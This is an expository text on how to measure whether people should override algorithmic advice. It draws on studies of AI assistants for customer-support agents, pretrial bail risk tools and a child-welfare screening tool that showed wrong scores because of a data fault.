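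The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Agents first needed a three-hour training session, only two people gave these sessions, and the budget limited the number of licences. Managers also avoided sending a whole team to training at once. Colleagues doing the same job therefore got access in different months, so the researchers could compare changes in agents' work after they got access with changes over the same months among agents without it.

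Access to the assistant raised the number of problems that agents resolved per hour by 15%, from a base of about two. Without an adjustment for differences between individual agents, the estimate was 24%. The agents who received the assistant had already been resolving more problems before they got it, so the higher estimate included some of the effect of their existing skill.

The gains went mostly to weaker agents. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more than before. The most skilled agents solved the customer's problem in a slightly smaller share of chats, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. New agents learned faster, and after two months with the assistant they performed as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not have it.

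On average, agents followed 38% of the suggestions. The fifth of agents who followed the fewest in their first month became about 10% more productive, and the fifth who followed the most became close to 25% more productive. This doesn't show that agents should follow more suggestions, because, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out, the agents who chose to follow them may have differed in other ways. Perhaps they were improving anyway, or the suggestions happened to suit their work. Most agents followed more suggestions as the months passed, which suggests that they found them useful. But growing use is poor evidence that the advice is helping, because the most skilled agents also followed more suggestions even though the quality of their work had fallen slightly.

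### Comparing followed and ignored recommendations

The same problem is worse when a company compares individual recommendations, because people tend to follow advice in easier cases. An agent who recognises a routine problem sends the suggested reply, while one with an angry customer and a strange fault ignores the suggestion and writes their own reply. The routine chat would probably have ended well without the suggestion.

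Suppose a company's suggestions make no difference to any chat. Half of its 1,000 chats are easy and half are hard. Agents resolve 90% of the easy chats and 50% of the hard ones. They follow the suggestion in 60% of easy chats and 20% of hard ones.

| | Easy chats resolved | Hard chats resolved | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion followed | 270 of 300 | 50 of 100 | 80% |
| Suggestion ignored | 180 of 200 | 200 of 400 | 63% |
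| All chats with suggestions | 450 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 70% |
| Same chats without suggestions | 450 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 70% |

Following the suggestions appears to raise the success rate by 17 points. A company that believed this figure might press its staff to override less often, and gain nothing. Comparing chats of similar difficulty would remove the error, but only if the company had recorded how hard each chat was. Agents often judge difficulty from details that the database doesn't record.

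The bias can also be in the opposite direction. If the weakest employees rely on the advice most, followed recommendations will have worse results than ignored ones even when the advice is good.

### The live control group

A company can avoid this comparison by withholding recommendations from a random share of its customers or staff, who form a live control group. Because the split is random, the two groups should have similar skills and similar cases. The company then compares everyone who had access to recommendations, whether or not they followed them, with the control group.

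In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report an experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. For four weeks in early 2024, 2,895 randomly chosen support agents had an AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Another 3,045 agents worked without it. The software logged whether agents sent a suggestion unchanged, edited it or ignored it. Agents with the assistant used its suggestions in 21.5% of chats and edited them in about a fifth of those.

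With access to the assistant, agents identified the customer's problem 8.2% (about three seconds) faster, and their average rating rose by 0.042 on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days did not change. Alibaba's rules determine which solutions agents may offer, so a faster diagnosis did not give them a better solution to offer.

These figures describe the effect of having access. To estimate the effect of using the suggestions, the researchers divided by the increase in use that access produced:

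effect of use = effect of access ÷ increase in use = 0.042 ÷ 0.228 ≈ 0.18 rating points

The division is valid only if access makes no difference to agents who ignore the suggestions. The researchers checked this with agents who had access but never used it, about 18% of the group, and found no significant change in their results. The estimate applies to agents who use suggestions when they have them, and might not hold for agents whose managers force them to.

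Comparing used and unused suggestions would have misled Alibaba. In the logs, agents with lower ratings and longer chats used the assistant more, which would have made it look worse than it was. Agents also used it more in a customer's first contact about a problem and less when they were handling many chats at once, which probably would have made it look better. Without the control group, Alibaba could not have known which bias was larger.

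Agents were not very good at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. Ni and colleagues checked whether the problem named in each suggestion matched the one that the agent recorded at the end of the chat. If a mismatch counts as a wrong suggestion, and every unused suggestion as an override, the correct-override and mistaken-override rates were:

| Agents, by earlier customer ratings | *h* | *f* |
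|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 63.0% | 59.6% |
| Highest fifth | 84.5% | 80.3% |

The best agents rejected more of both the correct and the incorrect suggestions, and were hardly more selective. The reference answer is imperfect because an agent who accepts a wrong diagnosis may also record it. Mistaken overrides do little harm here if the agent types a similar message by hand.

Access to the assistant harmed the best agents' work even though they rejected most of its suggestions. Their average rating fell by 0.28 points, and slightly more of their customers came back with the same problem. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted how these agents juggled several chats, because the agents spent more time away from each conversation after its opening stage. The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive. If it is right, an assistant can make someone's work worse even if that person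 follows no bad recommendations, and a log of overrides would not reveal the harm.

### What a test on past data leaves out

A developer can test an assistant on held-out chats by checking how often it suggests what a good agent wrote. This test cannot show how the customer would have responded to a different reply, which suggestions agents would use, or whether using them would change the outcome. For example, a model that recommends phoning customers who are about to renew their contracts can look excellent on past data because those customers do renew. A live control group that received no calls would show that these customers renew anyway.

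Records of past prices can look more informative than they are. Shops may lower a price when they expect demand to change, so the records mix the effect of the price with the effect of whatever prompted it. Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos (2024) analysed an experiment in which an American grocery chain set 389,890 random prices across 82 stores. Their paper, *Observational price variation in scanner data cannot reproduce experimental price elasticities*, found that the price changes in ordinary supermarket data were not enough to recover the customer responses that the random prices revealed. Researchers can reweight past records to estimate how a different policy would have performed, as they have for sepsis dosing, but only if the records contain whatever influenced the original decisions.

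A company that runs a live control group has to choose what to randomise, and the groups can affect each other. If it withholds suggestions from random chats, agents may use what they learned from suggestions in other chats. There is some evidence of this. When the assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied broke down, agents who had used it for a few months still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. Randomising by agent mostly avoids this problem. A company can also switch the system on and off for everyone at random times, but the effects of one period may carry over into the next.

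The groups also have to be large, because the effects are often small. Suppose a company resolves 70% of problems and wants to detect a rise to 71%. If 10% of customers are in the control group, the company needs about 18,000 customers in that group and 165,000 outside it to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. It needs more if it randomises by agent, since chats handled by the same person resemble each other.

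An experiment with a single control group also measures only one effect. Alibaba measured the value of advice that agents could override by comparing it with no advice. Kesavan and Kushwaha measured the value of the override itself by comparing advice that merchants could override with advice that stores had to follow. A company that wants to measure both needs three groups: one with no advice, one with advice that staff can override, and one with advice that they must follow.

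It also needs to keep some people in the control group after the first result. Alibaba gave the assistant to all its agents the day after the experiment ended, although use had risen steadily over the four weeks and was probably still rising. After that, it had no control group for measuring the effect of heavier use or of a new version of the model.

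## Bail recommendations to judges

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In many American courts, the judge first sees a score that estimates the risk of misconduct, which usually means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. The score often comes with a recommendation.

In 2018 a court commissioner in Dane County, Wisconsin, had to decide whether to release a man who had missed one court date and had three pending misdemeanour cases, one of them over an alleged attack on his fiancée. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that advises on such decisions, recommended a signature bond, which releases a defendant on a promise to return, without a deposit. The commissioner said it was a close call and followed the recommendation (Associated Press, 2019). The man came to court two months later with no new crimes on his record,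 but PBS Wisconsin reported that he broke his promise in October. Whether the recommendation was right therefore depends on when one checks, and nobody could have checked if the commissioner had kept him in jail.

### From a risk score to a recommendation

The PSA adds up points for nine factors covering the defendant's age and criminal history. It produces two six-level scores, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. Each county sets its own formula for turning these into a recommendation. The formula reflects the county's resources and how much misconduct it will tolerate, so the same scores can lead to release in one county and cash bail in another.

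*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes a similar tool in a large mid-Atlantic city. The tool recommends release without conditions for defendants with the lowest scores (about 25% of cases). For the middle range, it recommends release with regular check-ins by phone (11%) or in person (48%). It recommends detention for anyone with the top score for new crime (16%).

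The judge can override the recommendation for any reason by making a different order. Often that order is for cash bail, which this tool never recommends, and a large enough sum keeps a defendant in jail. Judges in the city overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall. They still took the tool into account, since the release rate dropped by almost 14 percentage points at the score where its recommendation changed from release to detention.

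Most of these tools use simple statistics and are only moderately accurate. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, cites a range of 0.64 to 0.73 on the standard measure of accuracy for six pretrial tools. If one defendant misbehaved and another did not, the tools gave the higher score to the one who misbehaved about two times in three, compared with half the time for guessing.

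### The selective-labels problem

Courts observe misconduct only among the people they release. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem because the release decision determines which cases get a label, meaning a known outcome. The problem affects evaluations of both the tool and the judge.

Suppose a tool recommends detention for 100 defendants. The judge detains 50 and overrides the recommendation for the other 50, of whom 15 go on to misbehave. A recommendation to detain is right if the person would have misbehaved when released, so 15 of the overrides were mistaken and 35 were correct. To calculate the correct-override rate *h* and the mistaken-override rate *f*, one also needs to know what the 50 people in jail would have done:

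| Detained defendants who would have misbehaved | Share of recommendations that were right | *h* | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 15% | 41% | 100% |
| 15 of 50, as among those released | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| 50 of 50 | 65% | 100% | 23% |

The court's records are the same in all three rows. The middle row assumes that the judge chose whom to detain at random. If the judge detained people because of something worrying that isn't in the data, the bottom row would be closer to the truth.

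When Angelova and colleagues assumed first the best and then the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Angelova and colleagues worked around the problem by using differences between judges. About 60 judges worked in rotating shifts, so defendants arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges almost at random. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants, but the strictest released just over 70% of them and the most lenient more than 95%.

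No judge released every defendant, so the researchers estimated what share would misbehave if all were released. They plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who misbehaved, fitted a straight line, and read off its value at a release rate of 100%, which was 14.7%. They then did the same using only defendants with scores below a given cut-off, to estimate the misbehavior rate if the algorithm released exactly those people. For everyone the algorithm recommended releasing, the estimate was 13.8%.

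Repeating this for many cut-offs gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate. The researchers could then compare each judge *j* with the algorithm:

Δ*ⱼ* = *Mⱼ* − *M*ₐ(*Rⱼ*)

Here *Mⱼ* is the share of the judge's released defendants who misbehaved, and *Rⱼ* is the judge's release rate. *M*ₐ(*Rⱼ*) is what the misconduct rate would have been if the algorithm had released the same proportion of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. A judge who agrees with the algorithm about who is riskiest but overrides it out of leniency gets a difference of zero. A positive difference means the judge is worse than the algorithm at telling who is risky.

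The method assumes that judges get comparable cases, that the fitted line holds at a 100% release rate, and that judges aim only to prevent misconduct. The extrapolation is fairly short because many judges release nearly everyone with a low score. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, the main result barely changed.

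That result covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges. On average, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had released the same number of people. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. The 90% figure is fairly precise, with a 95% interval that starts at roughly 78%. The 69% figure is much less certain, with an interval from about 42% to 97%.

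Angelova and colleagues also calculate that releasing everyone would lower the misconduct rate among released defendants from 15.9% to 14.7%. But because more people would be free, the number who misbehave would rise from about 13 to about 15 per 100 defendants.

### What set the better judges apart

About 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm. This was probably not luck, because a judge's performance in the first half of their cases predicted performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after correcting for noise.

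The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to identify the 10% reliably. To study what those judges did differently, the researchers counted as "high-skill" any judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%. This generous definition may well include some judges who did slightly worse than the algorithm. As a group, these judges still had a misconduct rate 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the other judges' rate was 3.5 points above it.

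The high-skill judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and at the same levels of risk, so a court that monitored only override rates could not have identified them. Experience, political party and having a law degree were not clearly related to being in the high-skill group. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in it, but that figure is very uncertain because there were so few judges.

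High-skill and low-skill judges seem to differ mainly in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. Low-skill judges were harsher on defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though these facts are only weakly related to risk. They were more lenient than high-skill judges when a court officer had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to the community, which is a useful warning. They also set cash bail more often, while high-skill judges more often ordered supervision or conditions related to drugs and alcohol. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill ones gave more weight to mental health, addiction and money, and less to race.

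Low-skill judges may also have overreacted to bad news. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they released unrelated defendants at a rate 5.6 percentage points lower over their next four shifts, while high-skill judges' release rate did not change. The difference between the groups is only borderline significant. All of these comparisons are also correlational, so teaching a low-skill judge to ask about addiction might not make them a high-skill one.

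### The randomised trial in Dane County

Every judge in that study could see the algorithm's advice, so the study cannot show whether the advice helped. A trial in Dane County tested this by giving the judge the PSA's scores and recommendation for a random half of eligible defendants. For the rest, the computer calculated a recommendation but the judge never saw it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. In each case, the judge chose between a signature bond and cash bail.

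| | Judge had not seen the recommendation | Judge had seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended release, judge set cash bail | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Tool recommended cash bail, judge released | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |
| All disagreements | 284 of 943 (30%) | 232 of 948 (24%) |

The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in about 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it and 24% when the judge had. Only the 24% are overrides. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who received the recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but that is the rate of agreement without the recommendations. A log of overrides would show 76% agreement and make the tool look influential, although most of that agreement would have happened anyway.

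The trial also deals with selective labels, because it can measure the difference in errors between the two groups without measuring either group's total. Suppose that 750 of every 1,000 defendants would behave if released. Nobody can observe that number, but randomisation makes it about the same in both groups. If judges with the advice release 600 of these people and judges without it release 580, the advice prevented about 20 unnecessary bail orders.

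Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the advice did not significantly change the overall share of wrong decisions, unnecessary cash bail, or misconduct after release. It also didn't clearly make judges better at choosing which recommendations to override. This isn't very surprising, since the advice raised judges' agreement with the recommendations by only 5.6 percentage points, and some of the extra agreement must have been with wrong recommendations.

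The algorithm never set bail alone in the trial, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how well it would have done. The range is fairly narrow because unknown outcomes matter only in the 159 of 1,891 cases where the judge set bail and the algorithm would have released the defendant. Even allowing for these cases, the algorithm alone would have set unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. The researchers gave the same facts to Llama 3, a language model, and it was also harsher than the judge, though it is too old to provide much evidence about current models.

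These results come from interim data covering about 40% of the trial's cases. The scoring is also somewhat unfair to the algorithm, because the researchers compared its single recommendation with missed court dates, new crimes and violent crimes separately. If it recommended bail because a defendant was likely to miss court, and the defendant was never violent, the recommendation counted as a mistake in the analysis of violence. Only 5% of defendants had a new violent charge, so most bail recommendations were bound to count as mistakes in that analysis.

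### How both results can hold

Angelova and colleagues found that most judges did worse than the algorithm, while Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the algorithm did worse than the judge. The results probably differ mainly because the studies tested different things. The first study adjusted the algorithm's cut-off until it released as many people as each judge did, so it compared how well judge and algorithm rank defendants by risk. The second tested the recommendations as given, using the county's own cut-off. That tool recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants, and judges imposed it on about 25%.

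The same algorithm can perform worse in one comparison and better in the other. As an invented example, suppose 20 of 100 defendants would misbehave if released.

| | Detained | Detained unnecessarily | Released and misbehaved | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 25 | 17 | 12 | 29 |
| Algorithm with its own cut-off | 36 | 25 | 9 | 34 |
| Algorithm with the judge's release rate | 25 | 16 | 11 | 27 |

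This algorithm ranks defendants slightly better than the judge does, but its harsh cut-off cancels out that advantage. If Dane County's tool is like this, the county could improve it by changing only the formula that converts scores into recommendations. Nobody has tested whether the tool would then do better than the judges.

The courts also differ. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges usually decided from a written report before a video hearing of less than five minutes, and a prosecutor was almost never present. In the Dane County case described above, the commissioner heard a defence lawyer and a prosecutor argue about bail. A judge who hears more may have better grounds for an override. Skill also varied so much among the city's 62 judges that Dane County may simply have had good ones.

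### Recommendations and blame

The Dane County trial tested the scores and the recommendation together. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a policy change in Kentucky to separate them. Judges there already had access to each defendant's risk level (low, moderate or high). In June 2011 the state added a recommendation not to set money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, without changing how it calculated the risk levels.

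Decisions without money bail became about 50% more common for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, relative to high-risk ones. The recommendation contained no new information about risk, so it should have had no effect on judges who cared only about that information. Part of the increase arose because the policy also obliged judges to consider the risk level, which Albright estimates they had previously used in only about 80% of cases. After allowing for that, the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% among defendants just below the high-risk line. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, even though any judge could see that they were low-risk.

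Albright's explanation is that judges want to avoid blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but if the judge was following a recommendation, some of the blame falls on whoever designed it. Selective labels make this incentive one-sided, because nobody finds out that a detention was needless and so the judge isn't blamed for it. A recommendation to release therefore shields judges from some of the blame for the only kind of mistake that others can see.

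Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found a pattern that fits this. Judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then went back to normal. Misconduct hardly changed. But neither study measured blame. Judges in an election year may want to look tough whatever the algorithm recommends, and judges in Kentucky may have taken the new recommendation as a sign of what the state wanted.

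If Albright is right, a recommendation can change what people do even if they learn nothing from it. The effect in Dane County was much smaller, perhaps because judges who had not seen the advice already released 85% of the people whom the tool would have recommended releasing.

### The wider evidence

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. The largest body of evidence they cite, a review by Viljoen and colleagues of 22 observational studies, found lower rates of incarceration (an odds ratio of 0.63) and reoffending (0.85). They call these reductions small, although an odds ratio of 0.63 would cut an incarceration rate of 50% to about 39%. A stronger reason for caution is that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Courts often adopt a tool as part of a wider reform, so comparing the years before and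 after can't separate the tool's effect from that of the reform.

They also describe work by Kleinberg and colleagues, who trained a more sophisticated model on bail cases. In simulations, it could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. But both results assume that the algorithm replaces the judge. Rambachan later reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want, and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic errors in predicting misconduct. That is far below 90%, but it is a minimum that counts only judges whose errors no reasonable set of priorities could explain.

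Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign in their review that judges rely too much on algorithms, and they note that the influence of a sentencing tool in Virginia declined over time. This is weak evidence against automation bias, because it does not separate wrong recommendations from right ones. Researchers could make that distinction in Allegheny County, where a technical fault gave call workers incorrect child-welfare scores. The review is also not systematic, and nearly all the research it covers is American.

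### Goals other than preventing misconduct

All these comparisons score judges on how well they predict misconduct, but judges may have other things to consider. For example, a judge might release a single parent who is slightly more likely to miss court, because the children would lose their home if the parent were jailed. A judge who did this would look unskilled in the study by Angelova and colleagues.

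The objection is weaker in the city studied than elsewhere, because the law there allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Judges may still have had other goals, so the researchers checked several. The results were similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent crimes. At least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group the researchers examined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally, so the others were not giving up accuracy for fairness.

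The researchers did not report separate results by family situation or employment, which are obvious reasons for mercy. They also weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society but used the lowest available figure for each category, so every violent offence, even murder, counted as an assault. Under that measure, a judge who detained people mainly to prevent rare killings would get little credit for it. These gaps could explain some of the overrides, but probably not why so many judges did no better than chance, or why low-skill judges were harsher on people without a telephone.

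Ben-Michael and colleagues let readers choose how bad each error is. If unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then misses court, the judge did better than the algorithm. If the person released instead commits a violent crime, the threshold is 0.35. Below those values, the data don't show which did better. The algorithm was not clearly better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

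The objection is much stronger at sentencing, because judges may also consider punishment and deterrence. In Virginia, judges departed from the tool's advice in favour of defendants who were married or employed, which could be a legitimate choice. They also gave Black defendants longer sentences than the advice implied, which is hard to defend on any of those grounds. A test of predictive accuracy would treat both kinds of override the same way.

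## Wrong risk scores in child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

Staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide more than 80 times a day whether the county should investigate a family. Since August 2016, they have used a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help them decide. For about the first year and a half, a technical fault made many of the scores wrong. The fault let researchers study how trained staff respond to wrong advice about real children, which would be unethical to test on purpose.

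### The score and the mandatory flag

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate some reports, such as those of bodily injury or sexual abuse. The county can choose whether to investigate the rest, which mostly allege neglect. A call worker takes down the allegation, looks up the family in the county's records and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision.

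The first version of the tool had two models, trained on reports from 2010 to 2014. One estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The other estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if the county did investigate. Both used the family's history with child welfare, the courts, public benefits and mental-health services. The tool turned each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and showed the worker only the highest score across both models and all the children.

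If any child's foster-care score was 18 or more, the tool also flagged the report as a "mandatory screen-in", meaning that the county should investigate. A supervisor could still approve a decision not to investigate, but had to document the reasons. The flag is therefore a clear recommendation that staff can override. A score without a flag is vaguer advice, though *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) argues that staff read 15 or more as advice to investigate and 9 or less as advice not to.

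The investigator who visits the family never sees the score. If the investigator opens a case and offers the family services, that is some evidence that the call worker was right to ask for an investigation.

### The fault

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) traces most of the wrong scores to the tool's live database queries, which sometimes returned zero instead of the correct value. A family with several earlier reports could therefore appear to have none. The researchers compared the scores that staff had seen with scores recalculated later from the correct data. Some differences were not errors, because the facts of a case can change after the call, for instance if the county comes to suspect a different adult.

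Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a longer paper with the same main title, counted the errors in 10,946 reports on which staff had a choice. The shown score was too low in 53% of them, too high in 24% and exactly right in only 22%. Many of the errors were mild, and only 10% of cases were off by more than five points. But a small error can move a score across the line for a flag, and the flags were often wrong:

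| | Flag shown | No flag shown |
|---|---|---|
| Report should have had a flag | 891 | 1,958 |
| Report should not have had a flag | 41 | 8,056 |

The tool failed to flag 69% of the reports it should have flagged and almost never flagged one by mistake, presumably because a false zero usually makes a family look safer.

A held-out evaluation set would not have caught this fault, because it contains stored records and the fault was in how the tool fetched records during a call. Running the tool in shadow mode and comparing its live inputs with the stored records probably would have revealed it.

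### Decisions when the score was wrong

If call workers had simply followed the screen, they would have investigated reports with the same shown score equally often, whether or not the score was correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that they did not. For reports with a shown score between 11 and 15, the approximate figures were:

| Shown score was | Share investigated | Share of those investigated that received services |
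|---|---|---|
| Too low | almost 60% | more than 50% |
| Correct or too high | 30% | 15% |

Staff also investigated about 30% of the reports for which they saw the lowest scores, but very few of the reports with the lowest corrected scores. When a report should have had a flag, they investigated it at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the foster-care score was more than 12 points too low.

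They did less well with reports whose scores were too high. Below the top of the scale, they investigated these about as often as reports that had correctly received the same score. At the top, they investigated 66% of all flagged reports and 57% of those flagged by mistake. With the corrected score as the reference answer, the correct-override rate *h* was therefore 43% and the mistaken-override rate *f* about 34%.

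That difference is small and rests on only 41 wrong flags. The 95% interval for *h* runs from about 28% to 58%, so these figures are weak evidence of whether staff could tell a wrong flag from a right one. Fogliato and colleagues see a hint of automation bias. Staff investigated wrongly flagged reports more often than similar reports without a flag, and investigators seemed to find less reason to act on them, though neither difference met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. There is good evidence, however, that staff avoided errors of omission.

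This calculation also counts a flag as "right" only if the model would have shown it with correct inputs. The model can be wrong about a family even with those inputs, so some of the 34% may have been good decisions.

### What the fault can establish about cause

Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the size of the error from the features of a case, which means the errors were not random. A false zero can only change the score of a family that has something in its records, so the affected families already differed from the others.

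Among reports with the same corrected score, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high if the shown score had been too low. The error itself can't explain this, because workers who trusted the low score would have investigated less often and workers who ignored it would have investigated equally often. The affected families were probably at higher risk in ways that even the corrected score missed. Investigators' decisions also suggest this, since the odds that they would offer services or reopen an old case were about 2.8 times as high. This extra risk could hide some automation bias, because staff might have investigated even more of these families if they hadn't seen the low scores.

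Fogliato and colleagues therefore claim only that staff did not follow the scores indiscriminately. The data can't show how many wrong scores anyone noticed. Even a worker who never looked at the tool would make decisions that fit the corrected scores better than the displayed ones, because the corrected scores are based on the same records the worker uses.

Staff took some account of the tool. After its launch, the share of reports they investigated rose from 65% to 77% among those that deserved a flag, and fell from 61% to 49% among the rest. The rise was about as large for reports that deserved a flag but did not show one. Fogliato and colleagues note that most of these still had fairly high scores, and suggest that the launch may have made staff pay more attention to family history in general. If so, the tool changed how staff judged families even when its output was wrong.

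To measure the effect of a wrong score, researchers would have to show some workers the right score and others a wrong one for the same report, as in experiments with planted errors.

### Access to independent information

De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff coped well mainly because they had other information. Staff knew what the caller had alleged and could open the county's records, where the family's history was still correct. Many had learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read those records. They also had the authority to disagree with the tool. The tool gave no reasons for its scores, and the researchers are less sure what effect this had. Showing the inputs might have exposed the fault, or it might have discouraged staff from checking the records themselves.

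This explanation is plausible, but it is untested because all the workers had the same access and authority. Correct information is not enough by itself, since the students in Skitka's flight simulation had it and still usually followed the faulty aid. The order of work may partly explain the difference. According to Cheng and colleagues, a call worker gathers the information and settles on a recommendation before running the tool, so a wrong score has to change an opinion the worker already holds.

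The information staff use to check a score also has to be independent of the fault. If the error had been in the county's records instead of the queries, staff would have had only the caller's account to compare with the score.

Staff overrides corrected individual decisions but apparently did not expose the fault, which lasted until December 2017. The county might have found it sooner by looking for patterns in the cases where staff disagreed with the scores, such as the many low-scoring families that staff chose to investigate and that then needed services.

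### Overrides and racial disparities

Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened if the county had let the tool decide alone and investigate every child with a score of 15 or more. They calculated that it would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap in the decisions staff actually made was 9 points. The county then sent the researchers better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in an *Extended Analysis* of the same question, repeated the calculations:

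| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The comparison is a little unfair to the tool, because a cut-off of 15 would have led to more investigations of both groups. Fogliato and colleagues avoided this by assuming that the tool selected as many reports for investigation as staff did. The tool alone would then have selected 66% of reports involving Black children and 51% of others, still a wider gap than in the staff's decisions (62% and 53%).

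Fogliato and colleagues found that staff responded to the score in much the same way whatever the child's race, and that the racial gap narrowed because of the other information they used. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post on the study by Cheng and colleagues, gives the example of a worker who checked criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs, and considered a ten-year-old prison term irrelevant.

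It is unclear whether staff were also more accurate. In the first dataset, the tool alone was right 51.0% of the time and staff 46.5%, but in the corrected data, staff were right 50.4% of the time and the tool 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was more accurate. The measure of accuracy is also poor, because it counts a decision to investigate as right if the child later enters foster care or someone soon reports the child again, and the investigation itself affects both outcomes.

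Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that the county never intended the tool to decide alone. They compare staff decisions with and without the tool, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the launch, reports involving a Black child were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation, and the tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points. It also roughly halved the racial gap in how often children were taken from their homes within three months. Two of the three researchers helped develop the tool, and the result assumes that the gap would otherwise have followed its earlier trend.

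Fogliato and colleagues found no such reduction, perhaps partly because of the fault. The reduction was largest among high-risk reports, the ones the tool flags, and the earlier studies mainly cover months when most flags were missing.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado. It found that access to the score reduced investigations of Black children by 13 percentage points, though the estimate is imprecise because only about 4% of the children in that county's system are Black. Rittenhouse and colleagues add that the trial found fewer hospital admissions for child injuries when staff could see the score. The trial is better evidence than the Allegheny studies that such a tool can help. But it randomised whether staff saw a score, not whether the score was right, so it can't show how well staff catch wrong scores.

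### Working around the score

Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions to study how they treat such scores. The caseworkers ignored scores in the middle of the range and paid attention only to very high or very low ones. When a score conflicted with their own view, they explained it away, for example by saying that the algorithm gave too much weight to the past, and they seldom changed their decision. People who work this way will resist correct scores as well as most wrong ones. If Allegheny's staff had the same habit, their good record during the fault is weaker evidence that they can spot errors.

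Call workers may not have known enough about the tool to judge its scores. Allegheny County DHS (2024), the department that runs the tool, reviewed research on its own staff and reported that call workers did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them. Some reran it with slightly altered data to find out. Some felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required. The department nevertheless treats what happened with the wrong scores as proof that staff use the tool without relying on it too much. The data do not fully support that conclusion for wrongly flagged reports.

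A worker who can change the inputs can also get a different recommendation without overriding anything. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) draws on interviews with 74 people involved in pretrial work, mostly officers who prepare risk scores for bail courts, and those officers' supervisors. In Virginia, an officer who formally overrides the recommendation must justify it in writing. But officers also decide on inputs that change the score, such as whether someone with 20 hours a week of informal work counts as employed. Some of these decisions leave no digital trace, so a log of overrides would miss them.

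### The tool in 2026

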